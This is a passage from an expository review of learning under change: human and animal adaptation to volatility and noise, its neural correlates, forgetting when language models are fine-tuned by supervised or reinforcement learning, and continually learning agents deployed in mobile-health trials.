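People also have difficulty when transitions change, as Momennejad and colleagues found in an experiment cited by *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*. But a planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards could have the same difficulty. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) compares 130 low-risk drinkers with simulated agents, including one such planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

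With the numbers above, this planner would switch to X after seeing each changed reward once, because its estimate for C would fall to 1.9 and its estimate for Z would rise to 9.1. After seeing each changed transition once, it would still give B a 70% chance of leading to C, so it would value A at 7.3 and X at 3.7 and wrongly choose A. After seeing each transition a second time, it would slightly prefer X, valuing it at 5.6 and A at 5.4. To rule out slow learning, an experiment would have to show people the new transitions often enough for any planner to learn them.

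### Learning rates under volatility and noise

Psychologists call the rate at which an environment changes its volatility. Behrens and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, had people choose repeatedly between two options whose chances of being correct changed over time. People tracked volatility about as well as an optimal learner and adjusted their decisions to it. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, reflected the volatility estimate when people saw each outcome.

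*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports average learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. The rates rise with volatility, as the Kalman gain does. But 0.39 is too high for estimating a mean that never changes, because it leaves about 24% of the noise variance in the estimate. People may have kept expecting change when there was none.

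Piray and Daw point out that early experiments on volatility could not vary noise separately. The rewards in those experiments were all or nothing, so the chance of reward also fixed the variance. Other experiments found that people learned more slowly from noisier outcomes, but didn't vary volatility at the same time.

Later experiments varied both volatility and noise. In the largest, reported in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026), 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements made the task volatile, and wind added noise by blowing the bags off course. The researchers measured learning rates directly, by comparing how far people moved the bucket with how far they had missed. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when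 there was more wind. The same pattern appeared among 723 people in two other tasks, one about finding treasure and the other about avoiding jellyfish, each with only two possible outcomes.

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, got a different result when 70 people chose between two shapes with varying wins and losses. They learned faster when volatility was higher but did not consistently slow down when there was more noise. When volatility was low, extra noise made them learn faster. An ideal learner given the same outcomes responded correctly to both volatility and noise. It behaved more like the participants when the researchers made its estimates of them coarser, which suggests that people often mistook noise for change.

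The instructions may explain the difference. Fang and Piray told people that the bird and the wind were separate causes, whereas Pulcu and Browning's participants had to distinguish change from noise using the order of the outcomes. A third experiment, in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, had an intermediate result. Noise lowered learning rates when volatility was high but had no effect when volatility was low.

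People also vary widely around the averages. About 14% of Fang and Piray's bird-task participants responded correctly to volatility but learned faster when there was more noise. Another 12% responded correctly to noise but learned more slowly when volatility rose. The first group scored higher on anxiety and depression and the second on gambling and related problems, but the differences were small. Across the whole sample, response to noise was unrelated to either set of symptoms.

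Evidence from animals is less consistent. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* reports that uncertainty changes how fast rats learn. But *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) notes that some studies found higher learning rates in more volatile environments and others found the opposite. In its own experiments, conditions changed only after thousands of trials, and fixed learning rates were enough to explain the animals' choices.

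### Separate signals for goals and uncertainty

*Factorized Prefrontal Geometry of Goal and Uncertainty* (Sung, Rigotti and Lee, 2025) investigated how people avoid mistaking noise for a new goal and giving up a good plan as a result. It used a sequential decision task in which both the goal and the uncertainty varied. In simulations, model-free agents faced a trade-off between flexibility when the goal changed and stability when outcomes were noisy. Model-based agents were flexible, but their stability varied. The human participants were both highly flexible and stable.

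Brain scans suggested a possible reason. In the lateral prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, activity patterns represented the goal and the uncertainty along partly independent dimensions. If each pattern were a point on a map, a new goal might move it east or west, and greater uncertainty might move it north. Another brain area could then read the goal from the east–west position even when outcomes became noisy. If both moved the point along the same line, that area could respond to a run of noisy outcomes as if the goal had changed. People with more separable and robust goal signals were more flexible and stable.

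KAIST's press release, *Uncovering brain’s secret to stable yet flexible learning*, compares this arrangement to sending several signals through one communication line without interference. According to the release, the brain also uses the information about uncertainty to choose a learning strategy. The researchers hope that AI systems with a similar structure would understand human intentions better and be safer to work with. Their evidence comes from simulations, human behaviour and brain scans, so these hopes remain untested. The release wrongly gives AlphaGo as an example of model-free learning.

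The link between brain signals and performance is a correlation. Separate signals may help people perform well, but people who understand the task better might also show clearer signals and make better choices.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that stability and flexibility can vary separately, rather than always trading off against each other. In *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference*, Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2025) define stability as ignoring distractions from the other task, and flexibility as being ready to switch. They analysed two experiments in which a cue told people which task to do, varying how often people had to switch and how much the tasks interfered with each other. Models with two separate dimensions reproduced important patterns in the data that models with a single stability–flexibility scale couldn't. The model that predicted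 best also allowed the two dimensions to influence each other. People can therefore have high levels of both, but some may still trade one for the other in some situations.

In these experiments and those of Kim and colleagues, people learned from the screen when the task or goal had changed, just as the driver learns of a new goal when somebody asks for toilet paper to be brought home. A driver who noticed only colder greetings at home would first have to work out whether the goal had changed or everyone was just tired. Success in signalled tasks is weak evidence that people could recognise unsignalled changes equally well.

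Animal recordings give some support to the idea of separate signals. *Different types of uncertainty distinguished by monkey prefrontal neurons* reports that one group of prefrontal cells represented uncertainty about the next feedback and another represented uncertainty about a change of context. These two kinds of uncertainty roughly correspond to expected and unexpected uncertainty. *Neural coding of choice and outcome are modulated by uncertainty* (Romero-Sosa, Yeghikian and colleagues, 2025) reports that in rats, uncertainty changed how the orbitofrontal cortex, but not the secondary motor cortex, represented choices and outcomes.

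The evidence for goal signals is less uniform. In *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, Böhm and Lee (2020) trained rats to remember a goal location and reach it from different starting points. They searched the firing of many prefrontal neurons for any known form of memory for the current goal and found none. The neurons' activity instead grouped places with equivalent roles in the task. Flexible behaviour may therefore not always require a lasting goal signal in the prefrontal cortex, at least in rats.

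### Single neurons, stimulation and lesions

Brain scanners measure changes in blood flow that reflect the combined activity of many neurons. Miranda and colleagues instead recorded 661 individual neurons in two monkeys performing the two-step task. The anterior cingulate cortex had the strongest signals for the combination of choice, transition and reward that planning requires. About 30% of the neurons recorded there represented model-based but not model-free values, and 18% represented both.

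Neurons in the striatum responded positively to the current reward and negatively to the previous one, as they would if they signalled a prediction error. But activity in one part of the striatum, the caudate, also depended on the structure of the task. After a rare transition, neurons there reversed how they represented the values of the chosen and unchosen options. As in the human scans, the same regions carried signals for both kinds of learning.

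The monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings, which may have made their brain signals more model-based. Miranda and colleagues also warn that the signals could come from a sophisticated model-free strategy. For example, a monkey might learn to recognise which second stage is currently better and store separate values for each case.

Researchers have to interfere with the brain to establish whether behaviour depends on the signals that recordings and scans detect. Smittenaar and colleagues did this by applying magnetic pulses to the scalps of 25 people, which dampened activity in the area underneath for at least 20 minutes. Each person did the two-step task on three days, after stimulation of the right or left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or of a control site at the top of the head.

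Stimulation on the right reduced planning compared with the control site and had no significant effect on model-free learning. This is causal evidence that the region contributes to planning. It is less clear that the right side contributes more than the left, because the effects of stimulating the two sides did not differ significantly. After stimulation on the left, people with lower working memory capacity relied less on planning than those with higher capacity.

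Lesion studies can test unsignalled changes too. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) studied monkeys that chose between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. In some blocks of trials, one picture was rewarded more often wherever it appeared. In others, one side was rewarded more often whichever picture was there. The monkeys had to find out which rule applied, and partway through each block the better and worse options swapped without warning.

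Damage to the ventral striatum impaired the monkeys when reward depended on the picture but had no clear effect when it depended on the side. Monkeys with amygdala damage did worse than healthy ones in both cases. Based on their models, Woo and colleagues suggest that the amygdala helps to adjust the balance between learning about pictures and learning about sides. This is a different kind of arbitration from that between habit and planning. Each group had only three to six monkeys.

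Lesion studies can show that a brain region matters without showing what it computes. Piray and Daw use simulations to explain effects of amygdala damage in earlier experiments as a failure to detect volatility, which makes the animal treat real changes as noise. Researchers could test this explanation by varying volatility and noise separately in experiments on animals with amygdala damage.

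## Fine-tuned and deployed agents

Developers often train an agent in two stages. The agent first learns from stored data or in a simulator, then from new experience. In the second stage, it has to improve without losing what it learned in the first.

### From stored data to live experience

In offline-to-online reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and then practises the same task live. The rules and goal stay the same, but the data change because other policies produced the dataset, while the agent's own policy produces the new experience.

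The same fine-tuning method can work well on one task and fail on another. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods. One keeps the pretrained policy and discards the dataset, and the other keeps the dataset and starts from fresh weights. Keeping the policy worked much better in a maze, while keeping the dataset worked much better for moving an object with a simulated hand.

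They propose that fine-tuning should protect whichever source is better, the policy or the dataset, judged by average reward. Suppose the pretrained policy averages 60 and the episodes in the dataset average 40. During fine-tuning, the agent's score falls to 45 and then climbs to 90. Li and colleagues break down the best score as

best score = better source + stability + plasticity

or 90 = 60 − 15 + 45. Stability here is the largest fall below the better source, and plasticity is the gap between the lowest and highest scores. An agent that started at 60 and collapsed to 0 for good would therefore have a plasticity of 60, although it had learned nothing. The equation is also true by definition, so the evidence for the proposal has to come from its predictions.

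To protect the policy, the researchers either collected 5,000 steps of new data before the first update or kept the offline method's penalty on unfamiliar actions. To protect the knowledge in the dataset, they drew half of each training batch from it, with or without resetting the network. They tested 21 combinations of task and dataset, each with three pretraining methods, for a total of 63 settings with ten runs each. In each setting, they compared the better method for protecting the policy with the better method for protecting the dataset's knowledge.

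| Better source before fine-tuning | Prediction | Settings where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy-based methods win | 24 of 32 |
| About equal | No clear difference | 2 of 8 |
| Dataset | Dataset-based methods win | 19 of 23 |

The prediction held in 45 settings (71%), and the opposite happened in only three. Always picking the policy would have been right 27 times, and always picking the dataset 25 times, so the rule is informative. It was least accurate where the two sources were about equal, although the methods differed by less than 0.1 in six of those eight settings. A version of the rule that used learned Q-values instead of average reward was right only 51% of the time.

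Too much stability also hurt performance. When the policy was a better source than the dataset, collecting data first beat the penalty in 27 of 32 settings, and the penalty did better only when the policy was already close to the best possible. When the dataset was the better source, resetting the network in addition to replaying the data improved results in 13 of 23 settings.

In a typical case where the dataset was better than the policy, Li and colleagues found that an agent fine-tuned without the dataset soon made enormous errors in its value estimates on the old data, and its Q-values diverged. Where the policy was better, the errors were about ten times smaller and the Q-values didn't diverge.

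After a goal change, an operator would have to rescore the old episodes under the new goal before applying the rule.

### Forgetting in language models

Developers fine-tune language models mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Data is "on-policy" when the current version of the model produced it.

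In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one new task at a time, then tested them on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. They used either supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model or reinforcement learning with GRPO, which scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, and a negative drop means the model improved slightly on the other tasks.

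| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
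| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO normally includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but removing it had little effect on forgetting except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. The source of the data mattered more. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting if the model generated new examples at the start of each pass through the data, but severe forgetting if it generated them all before training began.

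Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, both in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this distance on prompts from the new task with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

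KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y)/π(y)]

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the fine-tuned model's probability, and the sum runs over all answers.

Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" 60% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and a wrong answer the other 30%. Reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers can raise them in proportion, to 86% and 14%. Supervised training on a teacher who always writes "four" raises that answer from 10% to 100%. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further from the original. With π and π₀ swapped in the formula, the distances are log(1/0.7) = 0.36 for reinforcement learning and log(1/0.1) = 2.3 for supervised training.

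Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy, as measured by reverse KL divergence. Forward KL divergence was their best predictor of forgetting, but reverse KL predicted it almost as well in their toy experiment.

In that experiment, a small network first learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained further on the digits alone. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes, while measures of how much its weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

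The researchers then used supervised training with the correct labels that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on, which another method could use too.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Their correlation combines tasks with KL values from below 1 to above 1,200, which may hide a closer relationship within each task. In one Llama model, supervised training on another model's answers produced a larger KL but less forgetting than training on the Llama model's own answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved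 more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but learned the new task more slowly.

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* how copying a teacher's preference for "four" over "4" could lead to wrong answers elsewhere. In their simple linear model, the score for a kind of answer depends partly on its most favoured wording, so copying a teacher that has stronger wording preferences for one kind of answer than for others can make the model choose that answer when it is wrong. They prove that supervised training can cause such errors on an old task even if every training example is correct, while reinforcement learning that rewards all correct wordings equally causes none. The proof assumes that the model starts with perfect accuracy on the old task and no preferred wordings, but real language models have many such preferences.

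### The learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (November 2026) challenged the view that supervised training must cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated several published comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use software tools, a gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. For Llama 8B on general knowledge, where Chen and colleagues had found a drop of 38.5 points, a different setting matched GRPO's accuracy with essentially no forgetting.

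Developers who look only at the new task can miss settings that better preserve older abilities. On science questions, the supervised setting with the best new-task score beat a more balanced one by 2.2 points on that task but lost 7.1 more points on older abilities.

The disagreement isn't fully resolved. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that the model learned too little, but they didn't report combining it with smaller batches, which allow more updates per pass through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues searched many settings and still found a gap, though in a smaller model. Joshi and colleagues haven't yet retuned reinforcement learning in the same way.

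The researchers mainly compared supervised training with self-distillation, an on-policy method that doesn't use rewards. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer and learns from a slowly updated copy of itself that has seen the correct example. After the researchers tuned both methods for old and new abilities together, the results were similar on science questions and tool use. On questions from the US bar exam, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on old abilities, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. When the loss was limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and supervised training only 7.3. On-policy data therefore still helped on a task that supervised training couldn't learn well without forgetting.

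Neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes predicted severe forgetting, so developers have to test old abilities directly. They may not need many tests, though. Testing only general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same settings as testing all nine abilities in the study.

Most of the losses occurred when models had to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The models may therefore have kept some of the knowledge but become worse at using it.

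The match between teacher and student matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model forgot much more widely than a Qwen model when both learned from a larger Qwen model's answers. The supervised Qwen model even outscored the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test outside its training area.

Reinforcement learning can also cause problems that a general test of old skills might miss. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns of overconfidence and weaker instruction-following, and found that this training made models attempt many more factual questions instead of declining to answer. However, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction-following in several models after reinforcement learning, and *Breaking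 the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found no loss of safety.

Staying close to the original model could be a disadvantage when developers want to replace an old behaviour. Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never gives, and in a simulation by Chen and colleagues it also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. The models in the main comparisons had at most 14 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues caution that the link between KL divergence and forgetting may not hold in the largest models.

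### Agents in mobile health

Some of the best-documented agents that keep learning after deployment decide when a health app should send a message. HeartSteps, which encourages people to walk, has been deployed four times. According to Gazi and colleagues, the first deployment was for inactive adults in the American Midwest, the next two were for people with mildly raised blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth was for adults with obesity in the Southwest. Between deployments, the team also changed the actions in the MDP by removing messages that didn't work, the states by adding sensors, and the rewards by choosing different outcomes to improve.

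The team made these changes and redesigned the agent to fit them, so the agent didn't have to detect them. The first deployment used random choice instead of a learning agent to decide whether to send a suggestion, which gave the researchers data on the suggestions' effects.

For the second and third deployments, the researchers built an agent that learned online, separately for each person. One person provides too little data to learn how today's message affects next week's walking, so they estimated these long-term effects from the first deployment's data and kept the estimate fixed. The agent learned only the immediate effect, measured by steps taken in the next 30 minutes. The fixed estimate made learning more stable, but it came from a different group of people and could be wrong for the new group.

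The agent's probability of sending a message also never reached 0 or 1. This probably reduced reward somewhat in the short term, but it kept data coming in on both choices, much as DARLING's probing episodes do.

Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, ran in a clinical trial from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's agent, which decided twice a day whether to send each of 79 participants a message. People joined gradually and took part for 70 days each, so the group kept changing. Every Sunday, the agent updated a single shared model using everyone's data so far. Because each update included so much old data, a late change in how people responded to messages would have altered the model only slowly. The agent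 could react faster to changes in the state, which included direct observations such as a person's brushing over the past week.

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis. MiWaves had 122 participants for 30 days each, and its agent updated daily. In both trials, automatic monitoring caught problems such as database timeouts, lack of memory and failed connections to outside systems. These software faults could mislead an agent about people's behaviour. For example, missing data from a toothbrush could make it look as if someone had stopped brushing. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without dedicated monitoring, such failures can spread quickly and silently.

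The teams prepared fallbacks so that they wouldn't have to change the agents during the trials. If an agent couldn't make a decision, the system had a 50% chance of sending a message. It also left faulty data out of updates. In Oralytics, the system planned messages for the next 70 days every morning, so a phone that missed an update could use the previous plan. Even so, an engineering fault made the data from seven participants unusable.

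### Limits of field evidence

These trials show that an agent can keep learning in everyday use, but not how much the learning helped. Everyone in Oralytics and MiWaves received the learning agent, so there was no comparison group. The agents chose partly at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of sending a message, but they can't tell directly whether a fixed rule would have done as well. They also can't calculate the agents' regret, which requires knowing the best policy. The Oralytics team planned a randomised controlled trial as the next phase.

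Field reports also tend to cover only limited forms of adaptation. In clinical trials, researchers often have to specify the whole learning algorithm in advance, because changing it partway through could invalidate the results. Even an agent that learns online keeps the same policy between updates, which are a week apart in Oralytics. Many agents don't learn at all after deployment. The Gran Turismo agent, for example, trained against a varied population of opponents so that it could cope with different drivers without further learning.

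Operators also have little reason to publish failures, so the public record probably makes deployed agents look more reliable than they are. Recommendation systems, robots and industrial controllers face changing conditions too, but a health app that sends one or two messages a day provides little evidence about how well they adapt.
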